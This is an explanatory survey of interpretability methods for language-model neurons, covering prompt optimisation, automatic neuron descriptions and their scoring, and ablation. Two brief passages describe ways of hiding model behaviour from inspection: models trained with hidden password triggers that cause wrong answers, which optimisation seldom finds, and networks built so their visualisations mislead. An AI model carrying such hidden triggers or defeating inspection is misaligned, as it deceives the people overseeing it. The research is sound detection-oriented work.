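A token's cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives it, so text that the model finds predictable has a low average. The weight λ determines how much fluency matters. No single λ suits every neuron, so EPO keeps eight prompts at once, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10. It repeats three steps:

1. Use the gradient to estimate how much each possible token swap would improve each prompt, and list the 512 most promising tokens for every position.
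2. Make 32 new versions of each prompt, each with one token replaced by a random choice from the list.
3. Run all the new versions through the model and keep the best one for each value of λ.

The gradient only roughly predicts which swaps will help, so the third step measures the actual activations. The search also gets stuck easily, so every 30 rounds it discards all but one prompt and continues from that one. The output is a range of prompts, from fluent ones with moderate activations to gibberish with very high ones.

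Thompson and colleagues applied EPO to MLP neurons in Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. They ran it once on each of six neurons and studied two more in detail. For a neuron in layer 12, a fairly fluent prompt ending in "has not escaped entirely un" produced an activation of 4.95. A much less fluent prompt, "WEabINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un", produced 6.78.

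The clearest result concerned a neuron in layer 10 that responds to phrases introducing an example, including "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". The EPO prompts showed that it also responds to misspellings such as "exmaple" and to combinations such as "ie example, if". The researchers compared these prompts with the neuron's top 64 passages from 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of 4, close to the average of 3.7 for short pieces of the Pile, the EPO prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than those passages did.

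The result depended heavily on the starting point, though. Across 60 runs on this neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Only activations above about 5 come mainly from example phrases, so some runs would have missed the pattern. The other six neurons had only one run each.

A higher activation doesn't guarantee a better explanation either. For a neuron in layer 3, EPO found prompts that produced a higher activation than the best corpus example, which reached 4.6. But the prompts mixed words like "modules" and "subsystem" with numbered list items and the word "depending", and Thompson and colleagues could not work out what the neuron does.

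They also tested random directions in the residual stream, where much of EPO's advantage over searching a corpus came from strange text. With no limit on cross-entropy, EPO beat a search of a 100-million-token corpus. When they kept only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the corpus search did slightly better than EPO.

### Better searches in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly moved from neurons to sparse autoencoder features, which tend to have more specific triggers. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson et al., 2025) tested EPO on 205 such features from Gemma and Llama models and added two variants of the method. One periodically asks GPT-4o to suggest more natural versions of the prompts. The other keeps the most activating tokens and has a diffusion language model rewrite most of the rest.

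All three versions beat the top corpus example on at least about 95% of features. But Graham and colleagues allowed a cross-entropy of up to 9, which permits far less fluent text than Thompson and colleagues' limit of 6. Some of the prompts corrected a misleading impression given by the corpus examples. For example, one feature's top corpus examples were mostly about recent celebrities, but famous people from the past activated it more strongly.

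*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) improved the search method. It builds several starting prompts from the model's predictions, then alternates between swaps chosen using the gradient and swaps to which the model assigns high probability. It reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of 486 Gemma 2 2B features, and a higher activation than EPO on 78.6%.

The two studies disagree about whether EPO is better than GCG. Graham and colleagues found that EPO won on 92% of features, while Cardoso and colleagues found that GCG won on 63%. Differences in how they compared the methods probably explain most of this disagreement. Graham and colleagues counted only reasonably fluent prompts, which excluded most of GCG's output. Cardoso and colleagues ignored fluency and took the best of six independent GCG prompts.

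Cardoso and colleagues also had three raters, one of them an author, score prompts for 60 features from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the corpus examples). GCG prompts with higher activations tended to get higher scores (correlation 0.645), and ADAPT's prompts scored significantly better than GCG's. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG made no significant difference, so disfluent text can still show what a feature responds to. But the raters could see an explanation of each feature and its top corpus examples, so the scores measure whether a person can recognise a known pattern in a prompt, which is easier than discovering the pattern from the prompt alone.

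Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) apply gradient ascent to a different target in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, using it to find prompts that control traits such as sycophancy. For MLP neurons, *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* uses a language model to write inputs instead of searching for them. Given a description derived from a neuron's weights, the model writes ordinary sentences that should activate the neuron, along with neutral sentences for comparison. For one Gemma neuron, the sentences written for each of four descriptions produced significantly higher activations than the neutral ones.

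### From a high activation to normal function

A constructed prompt can activate a neuron without showing which of its tokens are responsible. To identify them, Thompson and colleagues replaced each token in turn with 32 alternatives and recorded how far the activation fell. A layer 2 neuron depended mostly on the last few tokens of its prompt, while a layer 17 neuron depended on earlier context.

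Showing that the neuron works the same way on normal text is harder. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built image networks in which a unit's response to synthetic images is unrelated to its response to natural ones. In one, a small added circuit detects whether the input is natural or synthetic. A unit in this network responds to feathers in real photographs, but activation maximisation produces a picture of a donut. Changing a whole layer's visualisations in this way reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

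Their second method, which needs no detector, adds units that stay inactive until an activation exceeds anything natural images produce, and then determine what the visualisation shows. This works because optimised images usually activate neurons far more strongly than natural images do. Researchers who optimise text often report the same gap as a sign of success, but it also means they are observing the neuron outside its normal range.

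We wouldn't expect an ordinary network to contain circuits like these, but Geirhos and colleagues also found that unmodified image networks process optimised images along largely different paths from natural ones. This problem may be smaller for text made of real tokens, especially if the text is fluent, though fluency doesn't rule it out.

Prompts that strongly activate the "example" neuron differ in how much they reveal about its normal use. People do type "exmaple", so finding that it activates the neuron adds to the description of what the neuron does in normal use. Hardly anyone writes "example f.ie.", which also activates it strongly. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the neuron responds to several phrases and that combining them raises its activation further. That is a useful hypothesis about how the neuron works, but we learn little from it about what the neuron usually does. Many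 unrelated prompts also produce activations of up to 5, and a search for the maximum misses them.

These searches can miss triggers too. Graham and colleagues trained models to answer science questions wrongly whenever a password appeared, then used EPO to search for text that caused wrong answers. EPO found a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and never found a password of two or three tokens. Swapping one token at a time gives no sign of progress until the whole password is in place. This search targeted the model's output rather than a neuron, but a neuron that activates only on a complete phrase would pose the same problem. Finding only one kind of trigger is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has no others.

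## Writing and scoring descriptions of neurons automatically

Reading top examples and naming neurons by hand is slow. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) report that their expert took about 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that rate, one person would need about nine years of full-time work to describe the 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters.

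Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to write descriptions of neurons. They also used GPT-4 to test the descriptions, which made it possible to score a description of every neuron in the model they studied.

### Describe, simulate, compare

The procedure for each neuron is:

1. GPT-4 receives some of the neuron's top-activating passages, with the activation at every token, and writes a short description of what activates the neuron.
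2. Another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, receives the description and a set of passages without their activations. It predicts the neuron's activation at every token on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is the description's score.

The simulator's prediction is an average of the numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability it gives each one. If it gives 6 and 8 a probability of 0.5 each, the prediction is 7. The score pools all the tokens from all the passages:

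r = Σ (a_t − ā)(s_t − s̄) / √[Σ (a_t − ā)² × Σ (s_t − s̄)²]

Here a_t is the real activation at token t, s_t is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Doubling every prediction leaves r unchanged, so a description only has to predict where the neuron is more active, not how large its activations are.

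Many neurons are rarely active, so a small random sample of passages might not activate them. Bills and colleagues therefore scored each description on five top-activating passages and five random ones, a scheme called top-and-random sampling.

They also tried a more expensive test, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, call the gold standard. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while the model runs:

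ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

D(simulated) measures how much this replacement changes the model's next-token probabilities. D(average) measures the change when the neuron is fixed at its average activation instead. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that does no better than the average scores 0. Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation because they found it was a reasonable proxy for this score. Neither score requires the description to mention the neuron's effect on the output.

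OpenAI, where the team worked, released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons. By OpenAI's count at the time, just over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8. The "vast majority" scored poorly, and the average was about 0.15. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models, and GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those written by people.

A low score can mean that GPT-4 described the neuron badly or that no short description fits. Bills and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation in layer 10, where the neurons had an average score of 0.147. They started from random directions in the layer's activation space and alternated between writing a description and adjusting the direction to match it better. The resulting directions averaged 0.718. The search optimised the score itself, so the comparison favours the directions, but it shows that the layer contains directions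 that are much easier to describe than its neurons.

### Testing the best descriptions on new text

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited 300 descriptions sampled from the about 1,700 that scored at least 0.8, roughly the top 0.6%. They treated each description as a strict claim that the neuron's activation is above zero on text that fits the description and on no other text.

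To test whether text that fits a description activates the neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and write a sentence containing each one. The share that activated the neuron is the description's precision, which averaged 0.64. To test whether words that activate the neuron fit the description, they searched a large corpus for such words and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fitted. The share that did is the recall, which averaged 0.50.

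The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), averaged 0.56. It was 0 when the researchers paired the descriptions with random neurons. GPT-4's descriptions therefore contained information about their neurons, but even the best ones were often wrong.

Some of the errors suggest a better description. For example, GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to days of the week. The neuron also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it often failed to activate on days without "on" before them. Another neuron, supposedly for small changes, responded just as strongly to words for large ones. In most cases, though, the extra triggers were unrelated to the description but formed a coherent group of their own, as we would expect from polysemantic neurons.

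The F1 scores had a correlation of about −0.1 with the original scores. All 300 descriptions had originally scored between 0.8 and 1, and correlations within such a narrow range tend to be weak. The result suggests that a description scoring 0.95 is no more reliable than one scoring 0.8, but it doesn't show that a score of 0.8 is no better than 0.1. The audit was also strict in counting any activation above zero as active.

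Vague wording makes such tests harder to grade. More than 30% of the descriptions in OpenAI's dataset contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues point out that "mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover all Italian food or only pizza ingredients.

### Why a wrong description can score well

Huang and colleagues explain the high scores with a hypothetical neuron that activates only on "2000" but is described as activating on both "2000" and "2001". Half of the description is false, so its precision is 0.5. The five top-activating passages all contain "2000", and the simulator correctly predicts high activations there. The mistake about "2001" will normally affect the score only if one of the five random passages contains "2001".

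Suppose "2001" appears in 0.1% of passages. The probability that at least one of the five contains it is

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005

The false description would therefore score as well as the correct one in about 199 cases out of 200. A sample would need about 3,000 random passages to have a 95% chance of including the word at least once.

The scoring scheme is better at catching descriptions that omit a trigger, because that trigger may appear in the top passages. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open-source tools for this work, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "stop" is too broad, while "don't stop" is too narrow. EleutherAI concludes that simulation scoring is biased towards recall, which favours the broad description.

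*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) fits 19 published evaluation methods into one framework, called NeuronEval. Each method compares a neuron's activations on some inputs with labels marking which of those inputs fit the description. The methods differ in where the labels come from, which inputs they use and which metric they use to compare the activations with the labels.

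Their introductory example is a neuron that activates on pets. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron activates only on the dogs and the cat. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either or both.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
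| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" a perfect score, and precision gives "dog" and "cat" perfect scores. Only IoU singles out "pet".

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two sanity checks. The missing labels test randomly deletes half of the correct labels, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test randomly adds false labels to the correct ones until the total doubles, which imitates a description that is too broad. A reliable metric should give a lower score after either change. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons, both in real vision and language models and in simulations.

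Only five of the 18 metrics passed: F1, IoU, ordinary correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve. Many of the others failed because they handle rare concepts badly. If a neuron is active on 10 inputs out of 10,000, doubling the number of positive labels adds 10 mistakes. Accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.9%, while F1 falls from 1 to 0.67.

Correlation passed when the inputs were a uniform random sample, but with top-and-random sampling it failed the extra labels test, where the score fell for only 60% of real neurons and 44% of simulated ones. It failed because, as in the "2001" example, most of the false labels land on inputs outside the small sample. The way Bills and colleagues sampled passages is therefore a bigger problem than their use of correlation.

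Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found another problem with top-and-random scores. On 400 of OpenAI's GPT-2 XL neurons, GPT-4's simulator averaged 0.160. Chen's alternative ignored the description and the text. It used only the order of the passages in OpenAI's files, which list the five top passages first, and averaged 0.227. Predicting each passage's true average activation at every token in that passage gave 0.288. A simulator could therefore beat GPT-4 by recognising the top passages, without knowing which words in them activate the neuron.

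Descriptions can still contain information that such shortcuts don't. Chen also tested 49 sparse autoencoder features on ordinary stretches of text, using a different simulator. The average correlation was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Chen concludes that readers can learn little about a description from the level of its published score, but did not find that published rankings are wrong.

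### A trained describer for Llama 3.1

Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, made the procedure cheaper and applied it to all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their most effective change was to write many descriptions of each neuron and keep the one with the highest score. For one neuron, five descriptions scored between 0.01 and 0.86. The worst was "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", and the best was a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB".

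Scoring so many descriptions with a large simulator would have been too expensive, so the researchers trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to predict activations directly. To train the describer, they had GPT-4o mini write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, then fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring ones. The fine-tuned describer then wrote 25 descriptions for each neuron in the model. The total cost was about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

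Because Llama's neurons are gated, Choi and colleagues described each neuron's highest and lowest activations separately. One neuron's highest activations came from text about the east coast and the eastern Sierra, and its lowest from text about Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest.

On a sample of 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and those written by a human expert, one of the researchers, scored 0.55. The expert could revise descriptions after seeing their scores, but tried only about three descriptions per neuron. Because the simulator had been trained on similar automatic descriptions, the researchers repeated the comparison with one without that training, and the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. The trained describer still scored higher than the expert, but the scores depended heavily on the simulator.

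For this reason, 0.61 isn't directly comparable with the average of 0.15 for GPT-2 XL. Choi and colleagues also scored descriptions on 20 top passages and, as before, five random ones, so a false claim about a word found in 0.1% of text would still usually go unnoticed. They report that some "bible" neurons activate on text unrelated to the Bible.

### Splitting a neuron into several meanings

A single description will be incomplete or vague if a neuron has several unrelated triggers. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) separates the triggers before writing the final descriptions. GPT-4o first writes rough descriptions of a neuron's top passages and splits them into single conditions, such as "activates at the symbol #". A clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar wording, and the condition closest to the centre of each group becomes a draft description. GPT-4o then revises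 each draft for up to five rounds. In each round it writes eight versions, and a simulator like Transluce's selects the one that best predicts the neuron's activations.

The researchers applied this system to the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. They found about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, but fewer than three in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Revision raised the average score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. They compared the system numerically only with a version without revision, so the results don't show whether splitting a neuron into meanings gives better descriptions than treating it as a whole.

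The counts of meanings are also uncertain, because the algorithm clusters sentences written by GPT-4o rather than the activations. For one Llama neuron, an ordinary description listed American towns such as Corvallis, Pullman and Rolla, usually in connection with a university. NeuronScope split this into the word "Rolla", towns known for an institution, and towns anywhere in the world. Each category includes the one before it, so they look more like levels of generality than separate meanings.

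In another example, GPT-4o's rough descriptions covered words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", but none of the six final descriptions mentions calculation. One refers to oddly placed double curly brackets. The system puts such brackets around active tokens before showing passages to GPT-4o, so this description is probably about the markup and not the neuron.

### Whether the model uses the described concept

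Even if a description predicts a neuron's activations perfectly, that does not show that the model uses the neuron for that concept. Huang and colleagues tested this with interchange interventions. They illustrate the test with a neuron that GPT-4 describes as responding to years. The model is given "The year after 2023 is", but the neuron is set to the value it would have on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024.

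The tasks followed the same pattern and included converting miles to kilometres, comparing years, changing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. The researchers made 256 pairs of sentences for each task, all of which GPT-2 XL could already complete correctly.

Many neurons share similar descriptions, so Huang and colleagues mostly swapped the values of groups of neurons at once. Each group contained the neurons with the highest-scoring descriptions for the relevant concept, and they counted how often the swap produced the expected answer. They compared these groups with random neurons and with neurons chosen for responding selectively to the relevant words in the test sentences.

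On most tasks, the neurons chosen by GPT-4's descriptions did about as well as random ones, though those chosen by descriptions of numbers did somewhat better. Neurons chosen by their response to the test words did much better than those chosen by description or at random. In the first layer, swapping the top 20% by this measure, which is hundreds of neurons, produced about 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. The researchers found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as expected.

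These results give us no reason to think that GPT-2 XL relies on a neuron described as a "years" neuron to work with years. The neuron could still contribute too little to change the answer on its own, or it could matter for a task that nobody tested. The comparison with the best group is also somewhat unfair to GPT-4, since the researchers chose that group using the test sentences.

### Describing a neuron by its effect on the output

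OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might make the next word start with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. A description of what activates the neuron would be the same in both cases, so recent methods also describe how the neuron affects the output.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested two ways to describe a neuron from its effect on the model's output. VocabProj compares the neuron's output vector with the vector for every token in the vocabulary, then gives a language model the 50 tokens the neuron promotes most and the 50 it suppresses most. TokenChange runs the neuron's model on 32 random passages, fixes the neuron at a high value and records which tokens' logits change most. VocabProj needs only one matrix multiplication but leaves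 out the effects of later layers, which TokenChange includes.

The researchers evaluated descriptions in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron according to the description and five that should not. The description passed if the neuron's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the researchers amplified the neuron while the model continued prompts such as "I think". A judge model then received the resulting texts and two sets from other, randomly chosen neurons, and had to pick the set that matched the description. Random guessing would succeed a third of the time.

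Descriptions based on top examples passed the input test 85.6% of the time on 2,560 MLP neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, compared with 89.8% for Transluce's descriptions. The output-based methods, VocabProj and TokenChange, reached 71.2% and 74% on that test, but they did better than the other two on the output test. Combining both kinds of evidence generally gave the best results, although Transluce's descriptions still scored highest on the input test.

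Neither test is demanding. A description passes the input test even if the difference in activation is tiny, and Oikarinen and colleagues warn that tests on generated examples favour descriptions that are too narrow. On the output test, success rates reached only about 45–50% for units in MLP layers. The output test also holds a neuron at a high value on every token, which may have effects that never occur in normal use.

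The two kinds of description often complement each other. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared them for 100 sparse autoencoder features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of features. For 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input one, and for another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together. For example, one feature activates on text about business competition and promotes words about war, which together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The remaining 13% had no clear relationship.

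Later systems describe both what activates a neuron or feature and how it affects the output. *Circuit Insights* (2025) gives a language model the tokens that activate a feature and those it promotes or suppresses, and asks for one or two sentences about its trigger and effect. The model is allowed to ignore incoherent lists, because promoted tokens often include unrelated words. *ADAG* (2026) writes the two descriptions separately. For the description of the output effect, it gives the describer prompts from a particular dataset, with a score from −10 to 10 for how much the neuron promoted or suppressed each possible next token. The neuron's effect on those prompts may differ from its effect elsewhere.

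Researchers can also use a feature's effects to score its description. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduces intervention scoring, which tests whether the effects of changing a sparse autoencoder feature are interpretable. This method was able to explain some features that input-based methods missed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that intervention scores in that paper correlated negatively with several input-based scores. If this is also true of neurons, selecting those with the best input-based scores could exclude many whose effects on the output are easiest to describe.

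## Removing a neuron and measuring what changes

An accurate description of what activates a neuron leaves open whether the model needs that neuron. Ablation tests this directly by comparing the model's performance with and without the neuron's normal value:

effect = M(neuron intact) − M(neuron's value replaced)

M is a measure of performance, such as accuracy or the probability of the correct next word, averaged over a set of test inputs. If a model gets 92% of sentences right with the neuron and 48% without it, the effect is 44 percentage points. A negative effect means the model does better without the neuron. When M is a loss, where lower is better, researchers swap the two terms so that a positive effect still means the model does worse without the neuron. The same procedure works for a group of neurons replaced together.

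### Choosing the replacement value

To remove a neuron, researchers have to replace its output with another number, because the next step of the computation uses that output. They can use zero, but zero isn't always neutral.

Suppose a neuron's activation averages 5 and stays between 4.9 and 5.1 on every input, and its output weight is 1 for a certain token and 0 for all others. It adds about 5 to that token's logit whatever the text, so it carries almost no information. Setting the activation to zero still lowers the logit by about 5, which divides the token's odds against any other token by e⁵, or about 148. Setting it to its average changes the logit by 0.1 at most. Zero ablation therefore makes the neuron look essential, although a constant could replace it with almost no effect on the output.

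Now suppose another neuron, also with an output weight of 1, has an activation of +5 when the subject of a sentence is plural and −5 when it is singular. Suppose also that plural and singular subjects are equally common. This neuron does carry information. The table shows how far each kind of ablation would move the logit.

| Ablation | Replacement value | Neuron always near 5 | Neuron at +5 or −5 |
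|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Mean | The neuron's average over a dataset | Almost 0 | 5 |
| Resampled | Its value on another input, chosen at random | Almost 0 | 0 or 10, equally often |
| Counterfactual | Its value on a matched input with a different answer | Almost 0 | 10 |
| Optimal | The constant that gives the lowest loss | Almost 0 | About 5 |

Counterfactual ablation is another name for the interchange intervention. It has twice the effect of zero ablation on the number neuron because it pushes the model towards the wrong answer as well as removing the signal for the right one. But it needs matched pairs of inputs, which are hard to construct for many tasks.

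Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a neuron's value can harm the model's performance. Deletion removes information the neuron carried about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, which can make the model process the input as if it were a different one, or give it a contradictory mixture of information that never occurred in training. For the neuron whose value stays near 5, nearly all the harm from zero ablation comes from spoofing.

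Their proposal, optimal ablation, keeps spoofing to a minimum by fixing the neuron at the value that gives the lowest average loss. Let g(a) be the average loss when the neuron is fixed at a. Zero ablation gives g(0), mean ablation gives g at the neuron's average, and resampling gives an average of g over the neuron's usual values. None of these can be lower than the minimum of g. All four methods remove the neuron's information about the current input equally well, so any loss above the minimum must come from the replacement value, not the missing information. The argument doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, whose replacement value depends on the input.

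However, the best constant depends on the test set. If every test sentence had a plural subject, the best constant for the number neuron would be +5, and ablating it would appear to do no harm. Mean ablation has the same weakness if the average comes from the test sentences. Optimal ablation also takes a lot of compute, because there is no formula for the best value. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and improves it with up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent for each component.

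### How far the methods disagree

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should continue with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation had 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation, 17.7% of the effect of resampling and 33.0% of the effect of mean ablation. By their argument, most of the damage measured with the three common methods was therefore spoofing. They ablated whole attention heads and MLP blocks, so the proportions could differ for single neurons.

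Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, tested individual units in attention layers rather than MLPs. They ablated a random half of these units in Mistral 7B, which normally predicts the next token correctly 60% of the time. Accuracy fell to 51% with their own method, which uses each unit's most common value, 50% with mean ablation, 48% with zero ablation and between 18% and 27% with resampling. Most of these units have values centred on zero, which explains why zero and mean ablation gave similar results. Resampling inserted values from unrelated or random text, so we would expect it to cause more spoofing.

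Zero and mean ablation can also agree closely when researchers remove neurons already selected for a task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) scored how necessary these neurons were in several models. With one selection method, the average score was 0.49 under both types of ablation. The neurons looked somewhat more specific to their task under mean ablation, where the gap between that task and other tasks was 36.1 points, compared with 29.4 under zero ablation.

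### Two units that carry grammatical number

Lakretz and colleagues used zero ablation to study how an LSTM makes verbs agree with their subjects. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb has to match "boy", although "cars" is closer. They used an existing language model with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia text but not specifically on agreement. Just before the verb, they compared the probabilities of its singular and plural forms, and counted the sentence as correct if the right form was more likely, so guessing would score 50%.

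The researchers generated sentences from seven templates, with 600 sentences for every combination of singular and plural nouns. They then set each of the 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and repeated the tests. Zeroing either of two units reduced accuracy noticeably more than zeroing any of the others. A dash in the table means that accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Type of sentence | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
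|---|---|---|---|
| The boys greet | 100% | – | – |
| The boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3% | 79.2% | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| The boy greets | 100% | – | – |
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2% | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |

Without unit 776, the network performed at chance on sentences with a plural subject followed by a singular noun. Without unit 988, it was close to chance on those with a singular subject followed by a plural noun. No other unit consistently had this effect on sentences with a conflicting noun, and no single ablation impaired performance on the easiest sentences.

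The controlled sentences were important for finding unit 988. On a test set of natural sentences, ablating unit 776 reduced accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but ablating unit 988 had no comparable effect. A natural test set mixes many kinds of sentence, so a deficit in one kind can have little effect on average accuracy.

### From a deficit to a mechanism

The ablations show that the network needs these two units for long-distance agreement, but not what each unit does. Unit 776, for example, might store the subject's number or help identify which noun is the subject. Lakretz and colleagues determined what the units do by examining their gates and connections.

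To store a singular subject's number, a unit should clear its old content at the subject and open its input gate to write the new value. To preserve that value, it should then keep its forget gate at 1 and its input gate at 0 until the verb. Both units did this, each for its own number, except that the input gate stayed slightly open for one more word. The researchers speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun carries the number.

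This pattern may also explain why each ablation affected only one kind of subject. The singular unit stores a strongly negative value after a singular subject. After a plural subject, its input gate should stay closed, which would leave the cell near zero. Setting the unit to zero would then change very little when the subject is plural, but when the subject is singular it would put the unit in nearly the same state as a plural subject does.

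The units' output weights show how the stored grammatical number affects the prediction. Each unit's weights to singular verbs are clearly separate from its weights to plural verbs, and their signs match the way it stores number. The singular unit's value and its weights to singular verbs are both negative, so their product is positive and raises the probability of those verbs. Two arbitrary units chosen for comparison had no such separation.

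The number units must also receive a signal that controls when they hold their value. To look for this signal, Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression to predict how many grammatical phrases were open at each word from the activity of all the units. A few "syntax units" had unusually large weights. One of them, unit 1150, stayed active from the subject to the main verb, even when another verb came between them, and then its activity dropped abruptly.

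Unit 1150 has exceptionally strong connections to both number units. Its weights to their forget gates are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average for incoming connections, and its weights to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below it. While its activity is positive, unit 1150 pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, the settings that hold a value. When its activity turns negative after the verb, it pushes the gates the other way and lets the units update.

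The evidence for unit 1150 is less direct than for the number units. The researchers ablated the syntax units as a group, which significantly reduced accuracy on most of the tasks with an intervening noun. They inferred unit 1150's particular role from its activity and connections.

They also found out why accuracy on the easy sentences didn't fall. Ten other units track the number of the most recent noun, which is enough when the subject comes just before the verb. Ablating these ten reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than ablating random groups of ten. Unit 776 may therefore still carry number information in "the boys greet" even though ablating it alone has no effect there, since other units carry the same information.

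### Setting a neuron to change a translation

Replacing a neuron's value with a chosen one can show what the neuron contributes and whether the model depends on it. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2019) did this in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, using LSTMs that translate from English. In these networks, an encoder processes the English sentence and a decoder produces the translation. The researchers studied the 500 hidden-state values in the encoder's top layer.

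Researchers in one study first used ordinary ablation, choosing which neurons to remove by how closely each one matched a neuron in a separately trained model, on the theory that different models learn the same important properties. In an English–Spanish model, zeroing the top 50 neurons lowered the BLEU score, which measures a translation's similarity to a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, by 15 to 20 points. Zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 to 3 points. Many of the top neurons tracked simple properties, such as a word's position in the sentence.

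To change a particular property, such as tense, Bau and colleagues looked for the neurons that best predicted it in the translated word. They then replaced those neurons' values at the source word with

α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the neuron's average activation for the current tense, μ₂ is its average activation for the desired tense, and β is a number the experimenter chooses. With β = −1, α equals μ₂, and a more negative β pushes the neuron's activation past μ₂. A change counted as successful if the matching word in the new translation had the desired property.

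In the English–Spanish model, this turned past tense into present in up to 67% of cases and lowered the BLEU score by about 2 points. Switching between singular and plural worked in at most 37% of cases and changing gender in 21%, even with five neurons at once. The researchers suggest that the network spreads number and gender over more neurons than tense.

In the successful cases, more than a single word ending changed. When the researchers raised one neuron's value at "parties" in "the interested parties", the Spanish translation changed from "Las partes interesadas" to "La parte interesada". The decoder made the article and adjective singular as well as the noun, so it used the neuron's value as information about the noun's number.

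Some of the examples, though, needed values far outside the range from −1 to 1 that an LSTM's hidden state can normally take. Bau and colleagues set a tense neuron to −20 to get the present tense in French, and to −50 in Chinese, which doesn't usually mark tense on the verb. These examples show that the decoder responds to the neuron in the expected direction, but they give little evidence of how much it relies on the neuron in ordinary translation.

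### Telling specific damage from general damage

If ablating some neurons ruins a model's arithmetic, the neurons may be important for arithmetic, or the model may no longer work at all. The usual first check is to ablate the same number of randomly chosen neurons. This can show that the damage isn't due merely to the number of neurons removed, but not that it is limited to arithmetic.

In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for units that were highly active on four very different kinds of prompt, counting the outputs of attention matrices as well as those of MLPs. Zeroing 90 such units in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, or 0.0072% of the total, reduced its scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, multilingual mathematics and programming to zero. Zeroing 90 random units barely changed the scores. The mathematics score fell from 49.6% to 0, so a researcher who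 had run only that test could have wrongly concluded that the 90 units were specific to mathematics, even with the random control.

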